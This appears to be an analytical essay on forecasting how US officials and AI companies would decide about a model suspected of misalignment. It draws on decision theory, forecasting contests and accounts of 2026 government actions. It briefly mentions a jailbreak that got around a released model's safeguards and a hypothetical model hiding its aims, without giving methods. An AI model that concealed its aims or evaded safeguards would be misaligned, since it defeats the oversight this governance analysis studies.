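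Haney also describes a president who was constrained and dominant on the same issue. By 2001, Congress, farm-state Republicans and Cuban exile groups all influenced the US embargo on Cuba. George W. Bush had hinted that he would allow lawsuits against foreign companies, but under pressure from allies he kept suspending the right to sue. Yet in 2004 a small circle around Bush cut Cuban Americans' family visits from one a year to one every three years. They worked through a "commission" that was really a committee of officials. Haney concludes that existing theories could explain a president who must persuade or one who rules by fiat, but not one who does both at once.

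A dominant president still needs people to carry out orders. Krause's *Unilateral Powers and Shared Executive Branch Governance* supports Andrew Rudalevige's argument that presidents share even their power to issue executive orders with the agencies. Presidents lack the time and expertise to manage some two million civilian employees, so their authority depends on whether those employees accept it.

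### Do better systems make better decisions?

The political scientist Tyler Jost tested this across countries in *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), which asks why leaders start conflicts that go badly for them. Jost argues that the answer depends on whether officials can reach the leader and whether agencies can see and dispute one another's information. Jost calls a system integrated when both are true. In a siloed system, each agency reports to the leader separately, so an army can exaggerate its chances without a diplomat to object. In a fragmented system, the leader shuts the agencies out and relies on a few confidants.

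Jost classified governments around the world since the Second World War and found that leaders with integrated systems miscalculated less in international crises. Case studies of China, India, Pakistan and the United States trace how information reached the leader or failed to. Jost argues that many leaders still avoid integrated systems because officials who share information can also unite against the leader. A leader who fears a coup or a party revolt may accept worse advice in exchange for safety.

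That argument also weakens the statistical evidence. If secure leaders are the ones who choose integrated systems, they may do better in crises partly because they are secure. The case studies reduce this problem but can't remove it. A narrow lesson for AI is that if intelligence officials test a suspect model and the civilian officials who know most about AI safety can't see the results, nobody can correct a mistake.

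Elizabeth Saunders, another political scientist, argues in *The Insiders' Game* (2024) that advisers, members of Congress and military leaders limit what a president can do about war more than voters do. These insiders can resign, testify or leak, so presidents bargain for their support, often by giving them part of the policy they want.

Saunders compared presidents' decisions about Korea, Vietnam, Lebanon, Iraq and Afghanistan. Presidents from the more dovish party tended to meet some of the hawks' demands for war because they feared looking weak. In 2009, for example, Barack Obama sent 30,000 more troops to Afghanistan after the military had pressed for a larger force, and announced when they would start coming home. Hawkish presidents met less resistance at the start, so they found it easier to begin badly planned wars.

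The evidence comes from a handful of wars fought by one country, each with many causes. If the pattern carries over to AI, a president known for backing the industry could order a pause with less political damage than a known critic could, since nobody would attribute the order to a long-standing dislike of the industry. Saunders's work also lets a forecaster largely ignore officials who would lose quietly and concentrate on those whose public dissent would hurt the president.

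### The Pentagon's label for Anthropic

Several large decisions the US government made about AI companies in 2026 are the closest available precedents for the hypothetical case. The first grew out of a contract under which Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Defense Department, which the administration also calls the Department of War. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

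In February Pete Hegseth, the secretary, gave Anthropic a deadline. He threatened to compel it to supply the model under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in emergencies, or to label it a supply-chain risk, which would keep its products out of defense work. Dario Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, because the first treated Claude as essential and the second as a danger. Anthropic did not comply. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products and gave the department six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label, and Anthropic sued.

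Model I explains the label well as a punishment meant to warn other suppliers, but badly as a judgment about security, since the department planned to keep using the product for months. Replacing software does take time, though. A Model II forecaster would have expected contracting officers to end the contract and buy from a competitor. Hegseth did use an existing tool, but Congress had designed it mainly for use against foreign adversaries. Model III predicts that officials who relied on Claude would have fought for a compromise, and if they did, they didn't get one.

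A personal decision by Hegseth and Trump fits better than any of these. This is consistent with Krasner's view that presidents dominate the bargaining when they care about the result. But the conclusion rests on the two men's public announcements, and memoirs may later show that a longer argument preceded the decision.

### A voluntary order and a forced withdrawal

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary program for testing advanced models. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking and cybersecurity agency, would decide which models were capable enough at cyberattacks to be covered.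 The order stated that this part of it did not authorize mandatory licensing of new models.

Model II fits the order's form, since the order gave familiar agencies tasks with deadlines of 30 and 60 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of these tasks resemble ones in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump had revoked on his first day back in office. Staff apparently still saw the same work to be done after the change of president. Model III fits the sentence on licensing, which looks like a concession to officials who feared regulation. Model III may also explain why the Treasury leads a program for testing AI. However, the text can't show who asked for what, and Model I would also predict a mild order from a president who wanted both speed and security.

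Anyone who relied on the text would soon have been wrong. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, a newsletter essay whose author is usually sympathetic to the administration, reconstructs what happened next. Anthropic released Fable, a public version of its powerful Mythos model with strict safeguards. Days later officials learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around some of those safeguards, and demanded that Anthropic withdraw the model. When Anthropic did not, the government imposed export controls that barred everyone except US persons from using Fable and Mythos. Anthropic had no way to check its users' status, so it had to withdraw both models worldwide. By some accounts it also had to stop using them itself, because some of its employees are foreigners.

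A single actor worried about hackers could have chosen these controls, since they did remove the models. But David Sacks, a close Trump adviser on AI, had recently praised OpenAI for widely releasing a model he considered about as capable as Mythos. If capability alone had driven the decision, OpenAI's model should have worried officials too. The difference could be the jailbreak, whose severity outsiders don't know, or the hostility left over from February. Hyperdimensional gives more weight to the hostility and compares the episode to a government banning a drug partly because it wanted an apology.

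Model II explains why officials used export controls. No procedure existed for recalling a dangerous AI model, so they used a tool they already knew how to apply. Two routines also conflicted. According to the Congressional Research Service, Trump directed the national security agencies on 5 June to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. That same month, the government forced one of the most advanced models off the market.

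Model III also has some support. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* describes companies negotiating with several agencies that were sometimes at odds. Amazon had reported the jailbreak, and one source told Axios that an agreed scale for jailbreak severity might have prevented the export controls. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had received a go-ahead from the government before widely releasing their latest models, though the White House insisted that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's release. The testing was therefore officially voluntary, but a company that skipped it would have taken a large risk.

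The most important thing outsiders don't know is who made the decision. Hyperdimensional says it is unclear which officials acted, how precise their demand was and why Anthropic refused it. Without those facts, an analyst can't tell a president's order from a deal among departments.

### The October task force

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord under which the companies would largely police themselves. Five days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that national intelligence director Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it. Its members include the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and Sacks, and it has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and the government's responsibilities. *Trump names national intelligence director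 Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

A Model II forecaster would have expected the work to go to a committee of the National Security Council, which already has procedures for coordinating departments. The council's staff still do some of this work. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) put one of them in charge of a committee on protecting the government's most sensitive computer systems. But AI policy as a whole went to a new body that reports outside the council's hierarchy, even though several of the new body's members also sit on the council.

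Model I can explain why a government would want a coordinator, but not why it chose this one. Model III draws attention to the membership, which includes a trade regulator and the head of the federal personnel office. The members reported so far do not include the secretary of state, who is a member of the National Security Council by law. Choosing the members and the chair is among the president's strongest powers, so this decision also looks personal. Trump chose the name himself, to fit his rebranding of AI as "super intelligence".

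The new channel soon developed routines. By mid-October the group had a charter, and *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the group was telling AI companies to report incidents. On 3 December it met OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic and Nvidia. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, publish a process for stopping models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, and have independent board committees meet by 31 January. The accord is non-binding and has no clear penalty for missing a date.

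### The NSA and the cryptography findings

In the summer of 2026, AI companies told the NSA that their unreleased models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all of them paused it. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models much more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

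In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography (Anthropic, 2026). They said these posed no immediate threat to the public. They had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted officials on what to disclose and when. They announced limits on access to the research but no pause.

Model I explains this well, since a government that wants to protect its secrets and deny China the method would ask for secrecy first and then warn people to change their encryption. But the public warning on 2 December was less unified than a single actor's should be. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two notices issued that day. In one, three agencies including the NSA found no immediate and widespread threat, while in the other the NSA alone described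 "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The notices are compatible, since a threat can be significant without being immediate, but two sets of officials evidently chose different emphases.

Model II would have predicted the NSA's request best. In 1977 an NSA employee warned academic cryptographers that publishing their work might break export law. The agency later negotiated a system in which researchers voluntarily sent it their papers before publication. Its 2026 request to AI companies followed the same pattern. The government also had a program for replacing vulnerable encryption, and *White House Releases Executive Orders on Quantum Computing* (Willrich, 2026) describes a June order directing agencies to prepare for attacks on that encryption. Even so, a forecaster using Model II would have needed to know in the summer that the companies had found something,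 which they kept secret for months.

The companies' part looks more like bargaining, since they held the findings and the NSA seems to have had little formal power over them. That may change, as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said the agency was considering sweeping restrictions on such research.

### What is known about Beijing

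The rival in an AI race may be Chinese, and outsiders know much less about how China would decide. Xi Jinping formally heads the Central National Security Commission, which the Communist Party created in 2013, and the party added a commission for science and technology in 2023. These bodies publish little about their meetings. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the party's top leadership group, that China needed systems for early warning and emergency response to AI risks. His remarks are evidence of what he wants officials to build, but not of who would run an emergency.

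Chinese decisions about regulation are easier to observe. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, published draft rules for chatbots and similar services. The final version, issued in July jointly with six other agencies, was softer. These changes suggest bargaining between ministries that wanted control and ministries that wanted growth. The rules apply to services offered to the public, so they would not cover an unreleased model that its makers suspected of misalignment.

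Model III may therefore describe routine Chinese policy, while in a crisis Xi may decide personally. Jost's Chinese cases suggest this arrangement can be dangerous. In 1969 Mao's forces ambushed Soviet troops on a disputed border island, and the Soviet response, which included hints of nuclear attack, alarmed Chinese leaders so much that many left Beijing. Historians learned only decades later how the decision to ambush was made. A forecaster should put wide error bars on any estimate for China today and shouldn't assume that its leaders are better informed about their own companies than Washington is about American ones.

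### The hypothetical company informs the White House

Suppose the hypothetical company's chief executive tells the White House about the ambiguous signs. Officials would first have to decide what kind of problem this is, because the label determines the action channel. An incident goes to Clayton's task force, and a cybersecurity threat goes to the NSA. The Commerce Department would handle export controls, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models. However, Axios reports an estimate that the center has $15 million a year for work that needs $84 million.

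Clayton probably controls the decision channel, since he leads the task force and oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. The NSA would then supply most of the analysis. Its staff are good at finding out what a model can break into, but that is different from finding out whether it is hiding its aims, and the testing program in the June order is built around cyber abilities. Former officials have played out AI crises in simulated council meetings, but there is no public procedure for judging a suspect model in a real one. Council members would likely do what they already know how to do, restricting access and keeping the matter secret. That would reduce the risk of theft but also keep out researchers who might be able to tell whether the model is hiding its aims.

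The law gives officials fewer ways to stop the model than its makers might expect.

| Tool | What it could do | Limit in this case |
|---|---|---|
| A request | Cover anything the company accepts, within hours | Nobody has to comply |
| Export controls | Bar foreigners, including the company's own foreign staff, from the model | American staff could keep using it |
| Defense Production Act | Demand information, or priority for government orders | Congress wrote it to make companies produce things, and its use to stop an AI model is untested |
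| Supply-chain label | Cut the company off from defense business | It doesn't reach internal research |
| Criminal law | Punish break-ins to computers | The model hasn't broken into anything |
| Seizure of the model | Put it under government control | No law clearly allows it |

In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. In an emergency, a president might still act before the courts could rule, since judges would need days or weeks. A company that wants government contracts may not sue at all.

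In practice, officials rely mostly on requests. In both the Fable and the cryptography cases, they asked first and issued a binding order only after Anthropic refused. An executive who has watched that happen will treat a request almost as an order.

A request is also the quickest way to deal with the rival. If the rival is one of the six companies in the accord, Clayton can call it the same afternoon. In the earlier illustrative figures, a company that counts harm to others did very slightly better by continuing than by pausing, because the rival might launch. If officials can reliably hold the rival back, pausing is clearly better, at 70 against about 47. If the rival is Chinese, none of the tools in the table apply to it, and officials who fear losing the lead have a strong reason to let the company continue.

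For the first two weeks, a forecaster might give a 45% chance that officials ask for access to the model and tighter limits while work on it continues, 30% to a request to pause, 20% to no decision and 5% to a binding order. The two known cases from 2026 suggest that a stop is more likely than this, but both involved dangers that the NSA understands well. Public cases are also a biased sample, since reporters rarely hear of models that officials quietly let through.

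The company's relations with the administration should change the estimates a lot. If the company were in Anthropic's position in June, the chance of a binding order might be 15%. A leak would have a similar effect, because officials would then need to show that they were acting. Trump's view would matter more than either, but a forecaster could learn it only if he announced it.

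## Has any of these models predicted decisions better than the others?

In 1968, Allison used each of his models in turn to predict when North Vietnam would surrender. The United States was still fighting the war, so he could not know the outcome.

### When would Hanoi surrender?

Under Model I, a country surrenders when it would lose more by fighting on than it could hope to gain. American bombing increased North Vietnam's losses, so it should have made surrender more likely. Allison accepted this reasoning but pointed out that it doesn't settle when a country will surrender. In the five past surrenders he had examined, every country fought on for some time after its expected losses came to outweigh its possible gains.

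Model II attributes the delay to how leaders learn that they are losing. They depend on their armed forces for this information, but armed forces tend to misjudge their own performance, and scattered guerrilla fighting makes the errors worse. Hanoi would therefore underestimate its losses, except those too visible to miss. Allison also expected early peace overtures to be bungled. No organization prepares a plan for surrender, so the diplomats' messages would clash with what the army was doing.

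Under Model III, people whose careers depend on a war rarely decide that it isn't worth fighting. Others in the government, such as economic planners, may have thought it futile from the start. A government surrenders when power shifts to these doubters, so North Vietnam would surrender after a change of leaders. Bombing could strengthen either group.

North Vietnam never surrendered. After its president, Ho Chi Minh, died in 1969, his successors kept fighting. In January 1973 North Vietnam signed an agreement that required American troops to leave South Vietnam but let its own troops stay, and in April 1975 it captured Saigon.

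The outcome doesn't strictly refute any of the three answers, since each described how a surrender would come about if it happened. It does count against the Model I inference that more bombing would bring surrender closer, which was uncertain under Models II and III. Models II and III also fit the United States, the country that did give up. American commanders reported progress in late 1967, shortly before a huge communist offensive surprised the public. President Johnson then decided not to run again, and his successor, Richard Nixon, began withdrawing troops in 1969. But Nixon took four years to finish the withdrawal, and anyone applying the models to Washington now already knows the result.

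Allison assumed in his question that North Vietnam would be the side to surrender, and applying the three models did not reveal the mistake. Someone who asks when an AI company will pause can make the same mistake by assuming that it will pause.

### Role-players and game theorists

In 1999 Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, wanted to know how its new competitors would behave. Its executives played the competitors' managers in a series of simulated trades. The result turned out to be right, but it was so far from what the executives expected that they ignored it and tried game theory, which one manager found "no help at all".

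*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) tells this story and then tests the two methods on real disputes. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, gave everyone the same description of each dispute and the same list of possible decisions. Some students judged which decision was most likely. Green also emailed 558 game theorists, of whom 21 made forecasts. Other students each took the role of one person in the dispute, met in groups and negotiated until they agreed or ran out of time. Each group's decision counted as its forecast.

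Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, dropped one dispute from the first set and added three. The figures are the percentages of forecasts that were right.

| Dispute | Picking at random | Students' judgment | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
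| American football players demand a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| One telephone company tries to buy another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel company managers consider buying new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee contests her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
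| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The role-players beat the game theorists in all eight disputes. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen by chance about once in 256 times. The advantage grew when Green took the most common decision among the groups that had role-played each dispute. That decision was right in seven of the eight, while the game theorists' most common forecast was right in three. Taking the most common decision works because groups that are wrong often choose different wrong decisions, but it fails when most of them choose the same one, as they did in the Dutch artists dispute.

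Experience didn't help the game theorists. Those with less than five years in the field were right 38% of the time, and those with more experience 29%. Before hearing the results, 77 academics, managers and others with an interest in conflicts typically guessed that game theorists would be right half the time and role-players 40% of the time.

The steel dispute most resembles an argument inside an AI company, because the managers worked for the same firm and had competing interests. Over half of the game theorists predicted that the steel company would buy no new plants, but it bought two.

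Green left one dispute out of the second study because the people on the other side, a drug's users, took no part in the decision. The drug company Upjohn fought to keep selling Panalba, a profitable medicine that regulators considered dangerous. Game theorists predicted this 84% of the time, role-players 76% and students using their own judgment only 34%. Model I may therefore do well when a company weighs its profits against harm to outsiders who have no say, which is roughly the position of an AI company with a suspect model. But this is a single case, and Upjohn's directors had a much clearer warning than the hypothetical company has.

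The contest tested game theorists more than game theory, because the experts may not have used much of it. Green had five economics students rate from 0 to 10 how far the experts had applied game theory, judging by their explanations, and the average was 2.2. Forecasts that showed more knowledge of game theory were right 48% of the time, compared with 33% for the rest, but the difference could be due to chance.

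*Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) argues that the first study's design favored game theory. But Armstrong was not independent of that study, because he had written up four of its six disputes and collected much of its role-play data. Eight disputes are also a small sample. Green compiled most of the lists of options after the disputes had ended, whereas a forecaster in a live crisis has to guess the options as well as the choice.

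### The CIA's computer forecasts

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, forecasts decisions by calculating how the people involved will bargain. Experts on the issue supply three numbers for each player: the player's current position, influence, and salience, which is how much the player cares about the issue. A computer then calculates whether either player in each pair would gain by pressing the other to change position.

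Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, sets out the calculation from his original model. The value of challenging a rival is

s × [P × W + (1 − P) × L] + (1 − s) × W

Here s is the rival's salience, used as the probability that the rival resists. P is the challenger's chance of winning if the rival resists, and W and L are the values of winning and losing. The player compares the result with the value of leaving the rival alone.

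Suppose the head of research at the hypothetical company wants the directors to stop asking for a pause. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and the head of research would win an open fight 60% of the time. If the directors are distracted and their salience is 0.3, the model treats this as a 30% chance that they fight back, so challenging them is worth 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 1, or 0.88. If they care as much as possible, they always fight back, and the challenge is worth 0.6. If leaving them alone is worth 0.7, the head of research will challenge distracted directors but not attentive ones.

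The CIA used this model for years. Stanley Feder, one of its analysts, found it accurate about 90% of the time, and Bueno de Mesquita puts the number of cases at more than 1,700. He concedes that most of the reported evaluations don't explain how they measured accuracy. Green noticed a bigger problem: the CIA analysts who supplied the model's inputs were also right about 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replied that Feder had separated roughly right forecasts from exactly right ones. The model was exactly right about 60% of the time, twice as often as the analysts. According to the Hoover Institution, Feder thought the analysts' reports were vaguer than the model's forecasts, even when they were right.

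The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had led the comparison of ten groupthink cases, was more skeptical. He objected that a 90% success rate means nothing without knowing how hard the questions were, since anyone can predict that it won't rain in Phoenix. If governments keep their existing policy in nine cases out of ten, a forecaster who always predicts no change will be right 90% of the time. Tetlock added that beating individual experts is not impressive, because a simple average of their forecasts usually beats them too.

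Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Judging Judgment*, replies by listing some of the questions, such as who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran and whether the 1991 Soviet coup would succeed. The answers were hardly obvious at the time. He also points to hundreds of forecasts that he and others published before the outcomes were known. His reply addresses the charge that the questions were easy better than it addresses the point about averages.

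To address that point, he tested a newer version of his model against the assumption that nothing would change. The model used only data from 1980 to forecast how democratic about 100 countries would be in each year to 2008. Assuming no change gave smaller errors during the 1980s, but the model did better after 1990. Bueno de Mesquita says the model had got "ahead of the world" by predicting changes that came later. A less generous reading is that it was wrong for ten years and then did better only because the Cold War ended. He also designed the model after those changes had happened, although he gave it no data from after 1980.

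The test is one of the few that bear on Model II's rule of continuity, and the result is plausible. The rule works over a few years but does worse over decades.

### Bargaining and procedure in the European Union

*Decision-Making Models, Rigor and New Puzzles* calls direct comparisons of how well different models predict "exceptionally rare in political science". The largest appeared in a 2006 book, *The European Union Decides*, by Robert Thomson and colleagues. They gathered experts' estimates of what each member government wanted on 162 disputed points in European laws, and placed each position and final decision on a scale from 0 to 100. Several teams then used the positions to predict the decisions.

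Procedural models relied on legal rules, such as who may propose a law, who may amend it, how many votes it needs and what happens if nobody agrees. Bargaining models relied on what governments wanted, how much they cared and how much influence they had. Leinaweaver and Thomson (2014), in *Testing models of legislative decision-making with measurement error*, report that procedural models had predicted less accurately than the compromise model, a simple bargaining model.

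Christopher Achen, who took part in the project, found that an average of the starting positions predicted decisions at least as well as any of the complicated models. The average weights each government's position by its influence times its salience, meaning how much the issue matters to it. The same method works for the hypothetical company if 0 means continuing unchanged, 30 means more monitoring, 70 means a three-month pause and 100 means stopping for good. The numbers below are invented.

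| Player | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 30 | 100 | 0.8 | 80 |
| Head of research | 10 | 70 | 0.7 | 49 |
| Head of safety | 70 | 40 | 1.0 | 40 |
| Independent directors | 70 | 60 | 0.3 | 18 |
| Main investor | 10 | 60 | 0.4 | 24 |

The weighted average is 34, which is close to the option of more monitoring. If the directors became as concerned as the head of safety, the average would rise to 40, which might mean more monitoring and a pause of a few weeks. The method can't account for the option of telling the government, because that isn't a point on this scale.

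Bueno de Mesquita's newer model adds a fourth number, which measures how strongly each player prefers holding out to reaching a deal. On nine European issues with data on all four numbers, its typical error was 7.7 points, compared with 12.5 for the simple average and 18.5 for his older model. But when he set the fourth number at 50 for every government, as he had to do for the other 162 issues, the newer model's mean error on the nine rose from 8.9 points to 22.2, compared with 11.8 for the simple average. Outsiders forecasting an AI company's decision also lack the fourth number, so a simple average may work better for them.

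Other scholars disagree about how much the European data can show. Slapin argues in *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union* that the experts' estimates contain too much error to distinguish most of the models from one another. Leinaweaver and Thomson agree that the error matters but say Slapin's result depends on an unrealistic assumption about that error.

Procedure seems to matter more when failing to agree would be very damaging. *Bargaining outcomes and success in EU economic governance reforms* (Franchino and Mariotto, 2022) studied negotiations of this kind between 1997 and 2013. The compromise model again predicted outcomes well, but so did a procedural model that treated failure to agree as damaging. The equivalent question for an AI company is whether a suspect model keeps running while the company's leaders argue. If they deadlock, it will keep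 running unless a rule suspends it until they agree to restart it.

### Which accounts the contests tested

Nobody designed these contests to compare Allison's models with groupthink, so each method represents one of the accounts only loosely.

| Method | Nearest account | Why the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Game theorists' forecasts | Model I | Most of them seem to have relied on ordinary judgment |
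| Role-play | Model III | The students had no careers or budgets at stake, and pressure to agree may have influenced them too |
| Bueno de Mesquita's model and the compromise model | Model III | The players in them behave like small rational actors |
| Procedural models | Model II | They use legal rules for voting, and leave out what staff have rehearsed |
| Predicting no change | Model II | It ignores new actions that an organization is practicing |

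The results favor accounts with several players over accounts with one. But Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *Applications of Game Theory in Support of Intelligence Analysis*, explains the blockade of Cuba much as a Model I historian would, as the option with the highest expected net benefit for President Kennedy. The success of his method therefore supports the idea that leaders calculate as well as bargain. Game theorists have also improved Model I by adding opponents and uncertainty, and the contests did not test a fully worked-out version.

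No contestant represented groupthink. The study of 19 crises tested whether careful procedure went with better outcomes, not whether groupthink could predict what a group would choose. Bendor and Hammond think Allison's models need "substantial reformulation", so it would be hard to say exactly which forecasts follow from each one.

### Exercises about AI crises

Role-play is also the main way people have rehearsed AI crises. RAND has run "Day After" exercises since the 1990s, at first about nuclear weapons. Players act as the president's advisers during an imagined future crisis, then return to the present and discuss what would have helped. In RAND's recent exercises on advanced AI, former officials and specialists play members of the National Security Council.

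Intelligence Rising, a game by British and American researchers, covers a longer period. Teams play governments and leading AI companies, choose policies and research projects over several turns, and learn the results from facilitators. In 2024, after 43 games over four years, the facilitators reported that racing between teams repeatedly made the imagined world less stable. Teams often reached international agreements, which then came under strain. Cybersecurity was very important, and unexpected crises could abruptly change a game's direction.

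The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027*. In its games, unlike most others, participants play the AI systems as well as the people trying to control them.

These exercises resemble Green's role-plays but are much weaker evidence of what leaders would do. Green's disputes had really happened, so he could check the answers, but no AI crisis like the ones in these exercises has a known outcome. He also ran each dispute with at least ten separate groups. In the AI exercises, the facilitators decide what each move leads to, so their own beliefs shape the later choices. If they think a pause lets a rival catch up quickly, players will learn to avoid pausing. People who volunteer for such a game are probably more worried about AI than the average executive, and they don't lose a job or a fortune by slowing down in the game.

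Organizers could make the exercises more useful by repeating one short case instead of playing through a whole future. For example, 40 groups could receive the same file on the hypothetical company, with the chief executive speaking first in half of them. A difference between the two halves would show how much a directive leader matters. Organizers could test Model III in the same way by changing one player's job, and Model II by giving some groups a rehearsed shutdown procedure. This is affordable, since Green estimated that writing up a dispute and running ten role-plays costs about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time. The results would show how the accounts work in a simulation, though they might not work the same way among real executives.

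### Combining the forecasts

A forecaster who can't tell which model is best can take a weighted average of the models' forecasts. This doesn't require a grand synthesis of Allison's three models, which he thought was "an issue for demonstration rather than assertion". Equal weights are a reasonable start because the evidence doesn't justify anything more precise.

Suppose the forecast is for "continue with more monitoring", and the models give it these probabilities. All the figures are illustrative.

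| Model | Starting weight | Probability it gave | Weight if the company does continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model I | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| Model II | 0.33 | 0.7 | 0.47 |
| Model III | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The combined forecast is 50%. If the company continues with more monitoring, the forecaster multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave this outcome, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Model II's weight rises and Model I's falls. But if each model gave the same probability for the next case as for this one, the combined forecast would rise only from 50% to 55%. Even after three such results in a row, Model II's weight would be only about 0.69, so one case is weak evidence about which model predicts better.

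A single case is even weaker evidence about which model predicts better when the models make similar predictions. The rough estimates of the chance that the hypothetical company would continue with more monitoring were 67% under Model I, 75% under Model II and 65% under Model III. If it did, equal starting weights on the three models would barely change, to 0.32, 0.36 and 0.31.

The number of cases a forecaster needs therefore depends on how much the models' predictions differ. If one model gives an outcome a 70% chance, another gives it 30%, and the first is correct, about nine cases would on average favor the first by 20 to 1. If the predictions were 75% and 65%, it would take about 130 cases. Forecasters can learn faster by looking for decisions on which the models disagree widely.

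Groupthink doesn't predict any particular option, so it serves as an adjustment to the combined forecast. A forecaster who knows that the leader has announced a preference can shift the forecast towards it.

### What a fair test needs

Forecasters have to write down their probabilities beforehand, along with the reasoning that connects each one to a model. Otherwise, a Model III forecaster who is wrong can always explain the error afterward by adding a player nobody had mentioned.

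They also need options that a stranger could tell apart. After the eight disputes ended, Green asked five people to compare each option with what actually happened. In three disputes, most of them thought that no option matched completely. Similarly, one judge might score OpenAI's response to the July break-in as a pause and another as continuing with more monitoring. A rule such as "a pause means that nobody uses the model for at least 30 days" would have settled the question in advance.

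Brier scores then allow a direct comparison of the models. Each score is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. If the company continues with more monitoring, a model that gave that decision a probability of 0.7 scores 0.09, one that gave it 0.5 scores 0.25 and one that gave it 0.3 scores 0.49. The comparison should also include simple rules, such as always predicting no change or always predicting the middle option, because a model that can't beat them adds nothing to the prediction.

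Decisions about suspected misalignment are too rare and too secret to provide enough cases to test the models, but smaller decisions are common. A forecaster could predict whether a company will delay a launch after a bad test result, publish its next risk report on time, or loosen a commitment when a rival releases something stronger. The deadlines that companies agreed with Trump's AI task force in December will provide some early cases. But a model that predicts well whether companies meet routine deadlines may do badly in an emergency, so the smaller decisions are only a partial substitute for decisions made in a crisis.

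The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI might also see warnings that never become public. If they recorded each warning when it arrived, with a forecast of what the leaders would do, they could eventually publish how accurate the forecasts were without revealing the details.
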